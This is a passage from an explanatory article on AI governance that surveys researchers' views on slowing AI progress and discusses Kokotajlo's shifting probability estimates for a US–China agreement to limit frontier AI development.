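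AI researchers disagree about whether slower or faster progress would be better for humanity. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. About 35% said slower global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress.

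Researchers were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removed the fear of losing to a rival. Most still did not choose a slowdown. This is evidence that rivalry does not explain all resistance to restraint, though the survey predates three years of rapid progress.

Opinion inside the companies may have shifted since. In an August 2026 Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo described a petition, signed by 1,000 AI company employees, that called for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. A petition counts only those who agree, so it cannot show what most employees think.

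### The odds of a deal

Some of the few published probabilities come from people proposing a deal. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's creators put the chance of their plan or something like it at 5–20% in late July 2026. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August, the host said Kokotajlo had recently raised his estimate from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Kokotajlo had also lowered the chance of Plan D, in which the United States races ahead without slowing down, from 30% to 20%.

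Much of the remaining probability is on other choices. The United States could slow down by a few months while keeping its lead, or slow down while holding China back through export controls, sabotage or military strikes. It could also join China in shutting down frontier development. Because a shutdown would need an agreement too, the probability Kokotajlo gives to some major US–China deal should be a little above 18%.

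Nobody can check an estimate like this against a series of similar cases, and a change of three points is too small to mean much. Kokotajlo has changed other forecasts considerably, moving his median date for transformative AI from 2027 to 2030 and then back to about 2028. He may also judge his plan's chances differently from someone with no stake in it, although a figure as low as 18% does not suggest that he is overselling it.

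The estimates also predate the September agreement on an incident channel and OpenAI's second pause, which might raise the odds, and the tighter chip rules of November, which might lower them.

Time is a further problem. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, while Asia Society expects technical exchanges and small agreements alone to take one to two years. If both are right, governments that want a limit in place before then will have to negotiate it alongside those first steps. The former officials in Kimmel's poll doubted that most of the first steps would succeed.
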